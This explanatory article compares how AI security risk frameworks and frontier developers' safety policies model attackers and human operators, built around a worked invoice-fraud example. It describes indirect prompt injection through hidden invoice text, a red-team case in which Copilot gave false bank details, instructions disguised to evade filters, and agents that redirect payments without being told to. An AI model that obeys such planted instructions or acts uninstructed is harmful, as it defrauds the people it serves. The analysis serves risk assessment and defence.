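# How AI security risk frameworks model threat actors and human factors

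## Where people enter a security risk estimate

A security risk framework is a published method for working out how an organisation's computer systems could be harmed and which dangers should get money and attention first. The older frameworks were developed for ordinary networks and databases. Security teams now apply them, along with newer ones written for AI, to chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

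Attackers choose whom to attack and how hard to try, while an organization's staff configure its systems, monitor alerts and clean up after incidents. Human factors are the properties of either group that affect how likely or severe an incident is.

A framework usually produces a risk estimate, a rating or number for expected harm that combines how often attacks occur, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2012 for federal agencies, treats the estimate as an aid to decisions, such as whether to authorise a system or which security products to install. According to the guide, assessments are often imprecise because they depend on the quality of the data and the skill of the assessor.

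### Attacks on AI systems and attacks made with them

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to read suppliers' invoices and prepare payments, which employees then approve. A criminal could attack this AI system by hiding an instruction in an invoice to replace the supplier's bank details with his own. He could instead use AI as a tool, cloning the finance director's voice and phoning the accounts department to demand an urgent transfer. The company would face this second danger even if it owned no AI.

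NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines released in December 2025, treats securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate areas of work. A third area covers the use of AI for defence. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin Procter, gives examples of AI-enabled attacks: deepfakes aimed at staff, fraud that uses generated text or images, and agents that exploit software flaws on their own. NIST's project page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, which matches the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

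An AI agent may do damage that nobody asked for. In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published practices for such cases. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in The National Law Review, explains that the agencies' new category covers only "uninstructed" actions. This excludes an assistant that obeys hidden text in an invoice, because an adversary gave the instruction. If an assistant redirects payments with no such prompting, the category applies, and the assistant itself is the attacker for the purposes of a risk estimate.

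### Attackers and operators

A threat actor is a person, group or AI agent that attacks an AI system or misuses one to cause harm. Its motive is what it wants from the attack. The ring that sends the doctored invoices wants money, while other threat actors want intelligence, disruption or status. A foreign spy service, for example, might break into the same assistant to learn who supplies a shipyard, without interfering with any payments.

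Capability covers the skill, knowledge, money, time, people and equipment that a threat actor can use. Analysts often rate it on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. The scale runs from amateur attempts (operational capacity level 1, or OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Opportunity is the chance to reach the target. Everybody has that chance if the company prints its invoice address on its website, but far fewer people do if its assistant reads only files from registered suppliers.

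Threat actors also change their behaviour, shifting their targets, methods or effort in response to defences, incentives or new tools. NIST uses the narrower term "threat shifting" for responses to defences and describes four forms: attackers may wait, pick a less protected victim, put more resources into the attack, or change the method. For example, a criminal ring whose hidden text stops working might start bribing a clerk.

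An operator is a person who configures, runs, supervises or relies on an AI system. Operator error is an unintended action or omission that makes harm more likely, as when an administrator leaves the assistant with permission to release payments without approval. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a clerk might approve a payment because the assistant has marked the invoice "verified". The habit persists partly because she is usually right. Written guidance tends to focus on the remedy. For instance, BLG's *NIST Issues Draft Of Cybersecurity Framework Profile For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Canadian law firm's note on the draft profile, calls for human oversight to prevent "over-automation risks" in AI-assisted defence.

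Uplift is the increase in a threat actor's performance, or in risk, that access to an AI system causes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides uplift by mechanism. Efficacy uplift makes each attack more likely to succeed, volume uplift lets attackers launch more attacks, and target uplift lets them attack larger, richer or better-defended victims. For example, a fraud ring that used to forge ten invoices a week by hand and now generates a thousand with AI has gained volume uplift, whether or not the individual forgeries have improved.

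### The four-factor formula

The basic calculation multiplies four quantities:

**Expected annual loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success**

"Expected" here means the average over many possible years. Murray and colleagues use these four factors in nine models of cyberattack, measuring harm in US dollars.

Motive mainly affects the first two factors, how many people want to attack and how often they try. It also affects the fourth, harm, because what attackers want determines which victims they choose and what they do once inside. Capability affects both the probability of success and the harm, since a skilled group can get past better defences and reach more valuable accounts. Opportunity limits the number of attempts. Operator error raises the probability of success when staff miss an attack in progress, and raises the harm when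 they mishandle or delay the recovery. Behavioural change is a shift in any of these factors after something else has changed, so it has no fixed place in the formula.

The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, an industry consortium's standard that forms part of the Open FAIR method, breaks the estimate down further. It calculates the number of attacks per year by multiplying how often threat actors come into contact with the asset by the probability that they act once they do. If 2,000 people a year could send the company a doctored invoice and one in ten does, the company faces 200 attempts a year. The standard treats motive as a trade-off, in which a deliberate attacker's probability of acting depends on the value he sees in the act, the effort he expects it to take and the risk of getting caught.

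In the same standard, whether an attack succeeds depends on how the attacker's capability compares with the strength of the defence, both measured in percentiles of the attacking population. A password that resists 80% of attackers will probably fail against a group at the 90th percentile. The standard warns analysts against assuming that the attacker will always be the most capable one, which would mean estimating what is possible rather than what is probable.

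The four-factor formula leaves out operator errors that can cause a loss without an attacker. For example, an employee may mistype an account number, and the assistant then pays a stranger. NIST lists such accidents as a separate type of threat source, and The Open Group gives the example of a technician who trips over a power cord, which causes a loss only if the plug comes out. An analyst has to add these losses on a separate line, as errors per year × chance that an error causes a loss × size of the loss. The rest of the arithmetic here covers errors that let an attack through.

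### A worked example

Suppose fifty threat actors each make four attempts a year on the invoice system, and each success costs $1 million. Technical defences stop most attempts, but 20% get through to the employees who approve payments, and those employees miss a quarter of them. The probability of success is then 20% × 25%, or 5%. Two hundred attempts produce ten successes and an expected loss of $10 million. (If the attempts are independent of one another, most years would see somewhere between four and sixteen successes.)

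| Case | Attempts | Pass technical defences | Operators miss | Successes | Harm per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 20% | 25% | 10 | $1m | $10m |
| Operators miss half | 200 | 20% | 50% | 20 | $1m | $20m |
| Operators recover slowly | 200 | 20% | 25% | 10 | $1.5m | $15m |
| New filter, attackers carry on as before | 200 | 10% | 25% | 5 | $1m | $5m |
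| New filter, attackers double their attempts | 400 | 10% | 25% | 10 | $1m | $10m |

If the employees miss half of what reaches them, the expected loss doubles to $20 million, even though the attackers and the software haven't changed. The last two rows concern the attackers' response. The company buys a filter that halves the share of attempts that get through, and an analyst who assumes behaviour won't change credits it with saving $5 million a year. If the attackers respond by trying twice as often, the saving disappears. They might just as well move on to another company, which would lower this company's estimate and raise the other's. Whether that counts as a reduction in risk depends on whose losses the estimate covers, and a government or an AI developer has reason to count both companies' losses.

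Since the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total, but some can grow more than others. A miss rate of 25% can rise at most fourfold, to 100%. The number of attempts has no such limit, and automation makes attempts cheap. Increases also compound. An AI tool that raised both the number of attempts and the probability of success by half would increase the starting estimate from $10 million to $22.5 million.

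In practice, the factors also affect one another. If attempts doubled and the company had no new filter, twice as many fraudulent payments would reach the same employees. If the extra load raised their miss rate from a quarter to a half, the expected loss would rise to $40 million, and the attackers would have caused the whole increase, including the part due to the employees' extra mistakes. Faster attacks could have a similar effect on recovery. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

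Averages can hide the same kind of dependence among the attackers. If ten of the fifty actors are skilled and succeed in 15% of their attempts, and the other forty succeed in 2.5%, four attempts each still produce ten successes. If the skilled actors instead make twelve attempts each and the others two, there are still 200 attempts and the average actor still has a 5% success rate, but there are twenty successes. The Open Group assumes that its risk factors are independent, which keeps the calculation simple. The assumption is weakest where the most capable attackers are also the most persistent, or where a new defence changes what attackers do.

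### Naming a factor and using it

Whether a framework mentions a human factor is a poor indicator of whether that factor affects its risk estimate. A simple test is to change the factor, hold everything else fixed and see whether the estimate changes.

Open FAIR accounts for motive in the probability of action, which its taxonomy defines with some care. Yet The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) says that analysts need not estimate this probability, or the frequency of contact, unless a control would change one of them or a decision-maker asks. This is sensible when a company has a reliable log of, for example, 200 attempts last year. That number already reflects both motive and opportunity, and estimating them separately would take time and add guesswork. But the log doesn't show what would happen if banks began to freeze suspect transfers within minutes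 and the fraud became unprofitable. Analysts would then have to estimate motive, because the control would change it.

Murray and colleagues also don't assign a number to motive. They define each attack scenario by the actor, the target and the method, because the intent follows from the actor and the method. Motive therefore helps determine which scenarios they model, and an analyst who wanted to know what happens when an extortion gang turns to sabotage would need a different scenario. Capability also affects the choice of scenarios. The team drops combinations it judges unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, so a judgement about people can exclude a risk before the calculation begins.

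NIST asks assessors to rate an adversary's capability, intent and targeting, and says these ratings can inform a score for how likely an attack is to begin. Its guide gives no fixed algorithm for combining them, and notes that some organisations prefer models that hold a factor constant, so two agencies could record the same intent for the same adversary and arrive at different results. Even when a factor is included, a change in it may not change the result. In the guide's sample table, an attack with a "high" likelihood of starting has a "moderate" overall likelihood whether its chance of causing harm is "low" or "moderate", so an operator's miss rate could double without changing that rating.

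A factor may also affect the estimate but have little evidence behind it. The expected loss in the invoice example depends on the employees' 25% miss rate, and a real analyst would need a source for that number. The available statistics often measure the wrong thing. *MORPHEUS* (Desolda, Greco and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 50 human factors that make people more susceptible to threats such as phishing and misconfiguration, and cites a finding that almost 88% of breaches stem from human error. That figure is a share of breaches, but the formula needs the probability that an operator fails when an attack arrives. In the invoice example, every successful attack got past an employee, so human error plays a part in 100% of the breaches whether employees miss a quarter of the attacks or half of them. The expected loss, however, is $10 million in the first case and $20 million in the second. An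 analyst would also need to count the attacks that employees caught to tell the two cases apart.

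## What NIST, MITRE and OWASP frameworks record about attackers and operators

NIST, MITRE and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publish much of the standard guidance on AI attacks. MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and OWASP is a volunteer body known for its lists of common software weaknesses. How much their frameworks record about people depends largely on what each framework uses as an entry. In NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, each entry is a task for the organisation using it. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning has entries for types of attack, MITRE's ATLAS for techniques, and the OWASP lists for weaknesses. All of them mention people, usually within an entry about something else.

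NIST's older general guide to risk assessment starts with the source of the threat, so it is a useful baseline. The doctored invoice from the earlier example is in scope for all of these frameworks.

### The baseline: NIST SP 800-30

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) sorts threat sources into adversaries, accidents, equipment failures and environmental events such as floods. Adversaries include lone outsiders, insiders, established groups, competitors, suppliers and nation states.

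The guide has five-step scales for an adversary's capability, intent and targeting. The capability scale covers expertise, resources and opportunities. The intent scale covers how strongly adversaries want to disrupt the organisation's work and how carefully they try to avoid detection. The targeting scale runs from adversaries with no particular victim in mind to those who study one organisation and repeatedly target it.

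The intent scale fits spies and saboteurs better than thieves, because none of its levels refers to profit. A fraudster who redirects one payment and disappears would score low despite having a strong motive, because he does not want to stop the company from working.

The guide's overall rating can stay the same when operators miss twice as many attacks or when attackers try twice as often. The guide's scale for attackers measures how likely an adversary is to start an attack, but not how often. Suppose the invoice ring is almost certain to try, so the assessor rates this likelihood as "very high". If the ring then doubles its attempts from 200 a year to 400, expected losses double too, but the likelihood rating is already at the top of its scale and can't rise.

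The guide's scale for accidents uses frequencies, from less than once in ten years to more than 100 times a year. An assessor can therefore record how often a clerk makes typing errors more precisely than how often a criminal attempts an attack. The guide explains less about why the clerk makes mistakes. It lists phishing and other ways of tricking staff as threat events, but it has no scale for how attentive or tired the staff are, so the assessor has to allow for that when judging how likely an attack is to do harm.

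### The AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile

NIST published version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation that builds or uses AI. It has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), divided into 72 subcategories that each describe something the organisation should have in place. One calls for an estimate of the likelihood and size of each potential impact, based on evidence such as past uses and incident reports. NIST doesn't prescribe a way to calculate either.

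NIST's framework covers attackers briefly and operators in more detail. Security and resilience together make up one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and one subcategory covers their evaluation. Separate subcategories cover who does what when people and AI systems work together, how proficient operators are, and how human oversight works. An appendix on human-AI interaction notes that in some tasks, such as perceptual judgements, a person and an AI system together can reach more biased decisions than either would alone. NIST lists this among issues that need more research and gives no rates for it.

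The generative AI profile, a companion document from 2024, adds twelve risks that generative systems create or worsen. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE framework for securing systems that contain AI, reproduces the list. The entry on "Human-AI Configurations" names automation bias, over-reliance, emotional entanglement and algorithmic aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. At the invoice company, automation bias makes a clerk more likely to miss a fraudulent payment, while distrust of the assistant may lead her to check the payment more carefully and catch the fraud. An analyst who knows only that this risk is present therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower the estimated miss rate.

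The profile mostly discusses attackers in terms of how AI helps them. It describes AI lowering the barriers to hacking, to large disinformation campaigns and to obtaining information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It doesn't estimate how many people those barriers were holding back.

If the invoice company followed both documents, it would name the people who approve payments, train them, write down how they oversee the assistant and test the assistant's security. These steps would improve and document its controls, but the company would still need its own figures for how many criminals send doctored invoices, how often they try and how many attempts its clerks miss.

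### NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), last revised in March 2025, has headings for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. It defines all three in relation to the system under attack, so it is not a guide to profiling attackers.

An attacker's goal is the security property they violate. They may disrupt a service (availability), make it behave wrongly (integrity) or extract restricted information (privacy). For generative AI, a fourth goal is misuse, which means getting around the owner's limits on the system's output. Redirecting a supplier's payment is an integrity violation whether the attacker wants to get rich or to embarrass the company.

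The taxonomy uses "capability" to mean access or control. For generative AI, it lists control of training data, control of the model, the ability to query it, and "resource control", the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will read. An amateur and an intelligence agency have the same capability in this sense if both can email a company an invoice that its model will read. Vassilev and colleagues mention skill and money elsewhere, warning that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can get around limits on queries, and that safety evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could exploit. But they provide no scale for either skill or money.

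Attackers' knowledge ranges from little or nothing about how the system works, in "black-box" attacks, to everything, in "white-box" attacks. White-box attacks include adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knows about the defences. Adaptive attacks cover part of behavioural change, because an attacker who knows about a filter can design an invoice to pass it. The taxonomy advises researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, because many defences look strong until someone tries an attack their designers hadn't foreseen. The headings for goals, capabilities and knowledge don't cover other kinds of threat shifting, such as moving on to another company or bribing a clerk.

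Operators appear mainly as people whose trust attackers can exploit. Businesses rely on AI for research and office work, and attackers can "weaponize the trust" that users place in it. The text also cites research suggesting that software engineers who rely too much on coding assistants may write less secure code.

Under this taxonomy, the doctored invoice is an indirect prompt injection, carried out through resource control after the company has deployed the assistant. According to the entry, the attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so text in a document can act as a command. No current defence stops every injection, so the entry suggests that designers assume some will succeed and limit the damage, for example by using several models with different permissions. The taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how an organisation should choose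 among defences.

### MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE built ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, from reports of real intrusions. It lists attackers' immediate aims, such as getting in or stealing data, as tactics, and the ways of achieving each aim as techniques. ATT&CK also has pages on known groups, such as the financially motivated FIN7, with the techniques that investigators have seen them use. A bank can therefore look up which techniques the groups that attack banks prefer, and defend against those first.

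ATLAS applies the same structure of tactics and techniques to attacks on AI systems. According to Kressel and colleagues, MITRE bases it on observed attacks and on "realistic demonstrations" by red teams, testers who have permission to act as attackers. A tactic describes only the attacker's immediate goal. "Exfiltration", for example, means that the attacker wants to get data out, whether to sell it, publish it or hand it to a government. ATLAS covers capability in somewhat more detail, since two of its tactics, reconnaissance and resource development, describe what attackers learn and acquire before an attack.

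One ATLAS case study closely resembles the invoice example. In 2024, researchers at the security company Zenity sent an email containing false bank details and hidden instructions to an organisation that used the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. When a user asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot gave the false ones. The case is good evidence that the attack can work, but MITRE labels it an exercise rather than an incident, so it does not indicate how often criminals try it.

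MITRE (2026) has since written code for emulating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and plans to release it publicly. If the invoice company ran such tests on its assistant, it could measure what share of the test attacks passed the technical defences, which the earlier example assumed to be 20%. The tests would have to resemble the invoices that criminals send. They also wouldn't show whether a clerk would notice the changed account number unless the company included its clerks in the tests.

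*SAFE-AI* connects ATLAS techniques to NIST's catalogue of security controls. It divides a system into four elements: the operating environment, the AI platform, the model and the data. Kressel and colleagues describe this set as comprehensive, so every risk must belong to at least one element. The people who operate the system, such as a clerk who approves payments, are not an element, although the paper notes that accidental threats can have consequences similar to those of attacks and deserve attention. An assessor worried about inattentive clerks would probably file the problem under the operating environment, which the framework defines in terms of infrastructure, networks, computing and storage.

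### The OWASP lists

*Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an online guide for security teams, covers three OWASP lists of ten entries each. They address language-model applications (2025), AI agents (2026) and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Each entry in the first two lists describes a weakness, suggests ways to prevent it and gives short attack scenarios.

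The doctored invoice belongs under prompt injection, the first entry in OWASP's list for language-model applications. If the assistant can also release the money without approval, "excessive agency" applies, which is OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or freedom than its job requires. Attackers appear only in the list's example scenarios. In one, a competitor plants false documents in training data, and in another, an attacker disguises instructions in code or a foreign language to get past a filter. These scenarios illustrate a motive and a response to a defence, but don't indicate how common either is.

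Readers who scan only the headings of OWASP's lists can miss human factors. The 2023 edition for language-model applications had an entry called "Overreliance". In the 2025 edition, OWASP moved the subject into the entry on misinformation, which describes users who trust a model's output without verifying it.

The list for agents gives "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" its own entry, which covers people who accept an agent's recommendations because it writes fluently and seems expert. In one scenario, nearly identical to the running example, a finance assistant reads a poisoned invoice and recommends an urgent payment, which a manager approves. An earlier OWASP guide to threats against agents, from 2025, includes attackers who overwhelm human reviewers with requests until they stop checking properly. The attackers' behaviour then changes the operators' miss rate, so an analyst who estimated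 the two separately would overlook the effect.

None of this yields a number, but OWASP's older Risk Rating Methodology, written for web applications, does. It estimates likelihood by scoring eight factors from 0 to 9 and averaging them. Four describe the attackers (their skill, motive, opportunity and group size), and four describe the weakness, including how easy it is to find and exploit. Suppose banks start reversing suspect transfers within minutes and the analyst cuts the motive score from 9 ("high reward") to 1 ("low or no reward"). The average falls by one point. In practice, criminals who can no longer make money from doctored invoices would probably stop sending them, and averaging can't represent that. Multiplying the factors could, because the product is zero if any factor is zero.

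### How the frameworks compare

In the table below, "mentioned" means a framework names or illustrates the factor, "used" means a published rating scale or formula takes it as an input to an estimate, and "absent" means no entry covers it.

| Framework | Unit of analysis | Motive | Capability | Behavioural change | Operator cognition | Operator error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-30 | Threat source and event | Used: intent scale | Used: capability scale | Mentioned: threat shifting | Mentioned: tricking staff | Used: accidents per year |
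| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | Organisational task, type of risk | Mentioned: disinformation | Mentioned: lower barriers to attack | Absent from the 72 subcategories | Mentioned: automation bias | Mentioned: operator proficiency |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Type of attack | Mentioned: "motivated" attackers | Mentioned: time and resources | Mentioned: adaptive attacks | Mentioned: users' trust | Mentioned: insecure code |
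| MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS | Technique | Mentioned: group profiles | Mentioned: resource development | Mentioned: evading defences | Mentioned: phishing | Mentioned: opening malicious files |
| OWASP lists for language models and agents | Weakness | Mentioned: scenarios | Mentioned: scenarios | Mentioned: disguised prompts | Mentioned: trust in agents | Mentioned: failure to verify |

Nearly everything is graded "mentioned", which covers both a full OWASP entry on misplaced trust and a passing phrase in AI 100-2. None of the frameworks written for AI calculates an estimate, so none uses a human factor in one. They are meant to give people a common vocabulary and a list of things to check.

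*Framework Mapping and Comparison* recommends combining OWASP, ATLAS and the NIST framework to get "a complete picture: the what, the how, and the governance layer". The invoice company could use the three together to identify the weakness, trace the attacker's likely steps and assign somebody to deal with the problem. With MITRE's emulation code, it might also measure how many attacks get past the software. It could work out the cost of a successful fraud from its own accounts. It would still need the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the share that clerks miss. All three depend on people, and the company would have to get them from its own logs, exercises with its staff or an informed guess.

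### Two studies of the frameworks

Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, compared 52 ATLAS case studies with OWASP's ten categories for language-model applications. They used directed content analysis, in which researchers sort cases into categories fixed in advance. They found "substantial but uneven alignment" and three kinds of gap. Some OWASP categories rarely appear in ATLAS. Some weaknesses are specific to one kind of data, such as images or text. OWASP's categories also don't capture what attackers do to prepare.

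The gap in preparation matters for a risk estimate and is the only one of the three that concerns human factors. The other two concern the lists' technical coverage. Suppose the invoice ring registers a web address that resembles a supplier's, buys access to the same assistant and spends a week testing hidden prompts on it. Each step is evidence of the group's skill and budget. Each also costs money, which raises the amount the attack must earn to be worth attempting. An analyst who uses the OWASP list alone would see the final prompt and miss most of this.

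Counts of ATLAS cases may not reflect how common each category is in practice, because the collection mixes real attacks with demonstrations and isn't a random sample of either. A category may be rare in ATLAS because criminals don't use it, researchers aren't interested in it, or victims don't disclose it.

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) covers three governance frameworks: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Five researchers read them line by line between May 2023 and May 2024, looking for recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written. They rated each concern for probability and severity. Four outside experts then reviewed some of the concerns, mainly the most serious, and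 the researchers kept those that at least three experts considered real or plausible.

The final list has 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. The most common cause was an under-defined process, meaning the text tells an organisation to do something without enough detail on how to do it securely. The researchers agreed closely, with scores of 0.84 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they read the texts in the same way, but it doesn't show whether attackers would exploit the concerns.

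The headline result, that NIST's framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed", is unreliable. The percentage is the share of the auditors' concerns that they rated high or extremely high, so it measures how serious those concerns were, not how much risk the framework fails to cover. The paper gives it as 69.23% in the results and 56.41% in the discussion, while the counts of concerns by risk level give 49 out of 78, or 63%. One table also swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI, and ALTAI's score for exposure to attack is 0.51 in one place and 4.23 in another. The individual criticisms are more reliable than the percentages because a reader can check each of them against the framework's text.

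Some of those criticisms involve operators. The auditors object that NIST calls for "regular tracking" without specifying how often or by what method, so an organisation could overlook problems in how people work with AI. They criticise ALTAI for leaving the boundaries of human-AI interaction unclear, and link its poorly defined processes to overreliance on AI in fields such as healthcare. They also cite a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car as a case of automation complacency, in which a person supervising a machine stops paying attention. But they sorted the concerns by the type of fault in the text, such as "ambiguous specification" and "data vulnerability", and don't report how many of the 136 involve human factors. Most of the other examples concern data handling, suppliers and vague wording.

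Experts rated how likely attackers would be to exploit each weakness, on a scale from "unlikely" to "frequent", but the questionnaire didn't describe an attacker. One expert may have imagined a teenager and another a foreign intelligence service. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed flawless implementation of each standard, so their method excludes operator error.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026), an industry group's review, likewise finds "significant gaps" in how existing frameworks, including those of NIST, MITRE and OWASP, address AI security problems. It calls for more investment and research to close them.

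### The case for leaving attackers out

One good reason to build a framework around attacks and weaknesses is that motives are hard to know. Hidden text in an invoice could come from a thief, a rival firm or a researcher who plans to publish the result, and the company that receives it may never find out which. If a framework required companies to record the attacker's motive, many of the entries would be guesses.

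An attacker profile can also go out of date quickly, because methods spread from people who can invent them to people who can only copy them. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack prompts that researchers develop on a freely downloadable model and that then work on closed commercial ones. Once someone publishes such a prompt, people who lack the skill to find it themselves can use it.

The most principled argument is that a defence should work no matter who attacks. Cryptographers have followed a version of this rule since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. White-box testing applies a similar idea to AI by giving the tester full knowledge of the system. A defence that withstands this testing will probably also withstand an attacker who knows less.

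Vassilev and colleagues point out a limit to the comparison with cryptography. Some ciphers have mathematical proofs of security under stated conditions, but the machine-learning methods in common use have no equivalent. The researchers also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. They still consider testing worthwhile, since it can make an attack harder than "would-be attackers' threshold of effort or capability" allows. But judging how much this helps requires an assumption about how many attackers have a threshold low enough to be deterred.

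Choosing between two imperfect defences requires the same assumption. An article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that "taxonomy alone is insufficient" and that security teams need frameworks to show them where to spend a limited budget. Suppose the invoice company can afford only one new measure and faces the same mix of attackers as before. Ten skilled attackers send invoices from suppliers' hijacked email accounts and succeed in 15% of their attempts, while forty others copy published prompts and succeed in 2.5%. A filter for known prompts would stop all of the copyists but none of the skilled group. A tool that detects hijacked accounts would halve the skilled group's successes but not affect the copyists.

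| Successful frauds per year | Everyone makes 4 attempts | Skilled attackers make 12, copyists make 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 10 | 20 |
| Filter for known prompts | 6 | 18 |
| Detection of hijacked accounts | 7 | 11 |

The company receives 200 doctored invoices a year in both cases, and each defence's effectiveness against each group is also the same. If everyone makes four attempts, the filter is slightly better. If the skilled attackers are more persistent, detecting hijacked accounts prevents seven more frauds a year than the filter does, worth $7 million. The company can't choose between the defences using a catalogue of techniques or tests of the two products.

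The company can do this without knowing its attackers well. It can try several plausible mixes of attackers, perhaps based on RAND's capability levels, and check whether the same defence ranks first each time. If it does, the missing information doesn't affect the decision. If the ranking changes, as it does here, the company should find out who sends the invoices before it buys anything.

It could also look for a measure that works against both groups, such as paying only into accounts on a list that the assistant can't alter. This is close to the ideal of a defence that works against any attacker, but somebody has to maintain the list and suppliers will sometimes get their money late. If the upkeep and delays cost $12 million a year and the list stopped every fraud, it would be worth the cost to prevent twenty frauds of $1 million each, but not ten.

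## How AI developers describe the attackers they plan for

The invoice company can study its logs to find out who attacks it, but a developer about to release a new AI model has no such logs yet and must decide in advance which attackers to plan for. Many large developers record that decision in a frontier safety policy, a published document that explains how the company will test its most capable models for severe dangers and respond to any it finds. Most of these policies mention some kind of person, such as a novice, a science graduate or a professional hacker.

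### How a policy ties safeguards to an actor

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, such as blocking dangerous requests, restricting who may use the model and protecting it better against theft.

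A threshold often specifies both an actor and a task. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons applies if a model gives novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat. Its "Critical" threshold applies if a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work itself with the right equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches "High", and also during development if the model reaches "Critical".

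A model that explains laboratory methods clearly but has nothing new to offer a virologist could cross the threshold for novices and stay well below the one for experts. If the policy described only experts, that model would trigger no safeguards. The two thresholds also correspond to different parts of the four-factor formula. Helping novices mainly increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, while helping experts design new weapons mainly increases the harm each attack could do.

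### From a student with $1 million to no attacker at all

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies as of 21 April 2026. His survey, part of a master's project at Tsinghua University, covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Magic, an AI company that develops coding models, gives one of the most specific descriptions of an attacker. Its 2024 policy refers to "a talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" who spends three months and $1 million of computing power on an attack. The policy's threshold applies if this person would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. To test this, a team could recruit strong computer science students, give them three months and the computing budget, and see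 how far they get against a replica of a power company's network.

Most of the other descriptions are less detailed. Amazon describes a cyber attacker with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive operations, but states no budget or deadline. Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor" and Google DeepMind to "well-resourced state actors", without defining either. Zhang found no description of an attacker in the policies of Cohere, NAVER or Nvidia. He also found none for cyberattacks in Anthropic's policy, although METR lists cyber operations among the dangers that an earlier version covered.

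The labels can also mean different things at different companies. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a "basic" technical background, while Microsoft gives similar education as its example of a "medium-skilled" actor. If both companies reported that a model gave "low-skilled" people no significant help with a weapon, they might have tested people with very different training.

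Zhang points out that several of the same companies say they want realistic tests. Meta, for example, wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries". But testers can't judge whether a test is realistic until they know which attackers it should imitate. For instance, whether they should count a model as dangerous if it succeeds once in five attempts, or once in a hundred, depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

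Zhang's quotations largely match METR's excerpts where the two overlap, apart from later revisions. Some of those revisions change which attackers a policy covers. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the higher CBRN threshold concerned "moderately resourced state programs". Version 3.1, from April 2026, gives the example of "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", which need not work for a state. The newer wording could therefore cover a wealthy sect with its own chemists, which the older wording would not.

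Meta's older thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the older policy in 2026, changed the test to whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. A model that helps skilled attackers who could eventually succeed without it might not have met the older test, but it could meet the newer one if it helps them enough.

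Developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release models for anyone to download, have largely not published descriptions of attackers. Zhang argues that these developers need such descriptions most urgently. They can't recall a downloaded model or see what people do with it, so a mistake about who might misuse it is hard to correct after release.

### RAND's five levels

Developers also have to plan for people who would steal a model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. RAND (2024) created its five operational capacity levels to help developers protect weights, drawing on published sources and interviews with 32 experts.

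| Level | People | Time | Maximum budget | Skill | Existing resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | Limited professional expertise | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | Broadly capable in information security | Personal hacking infrastructure |
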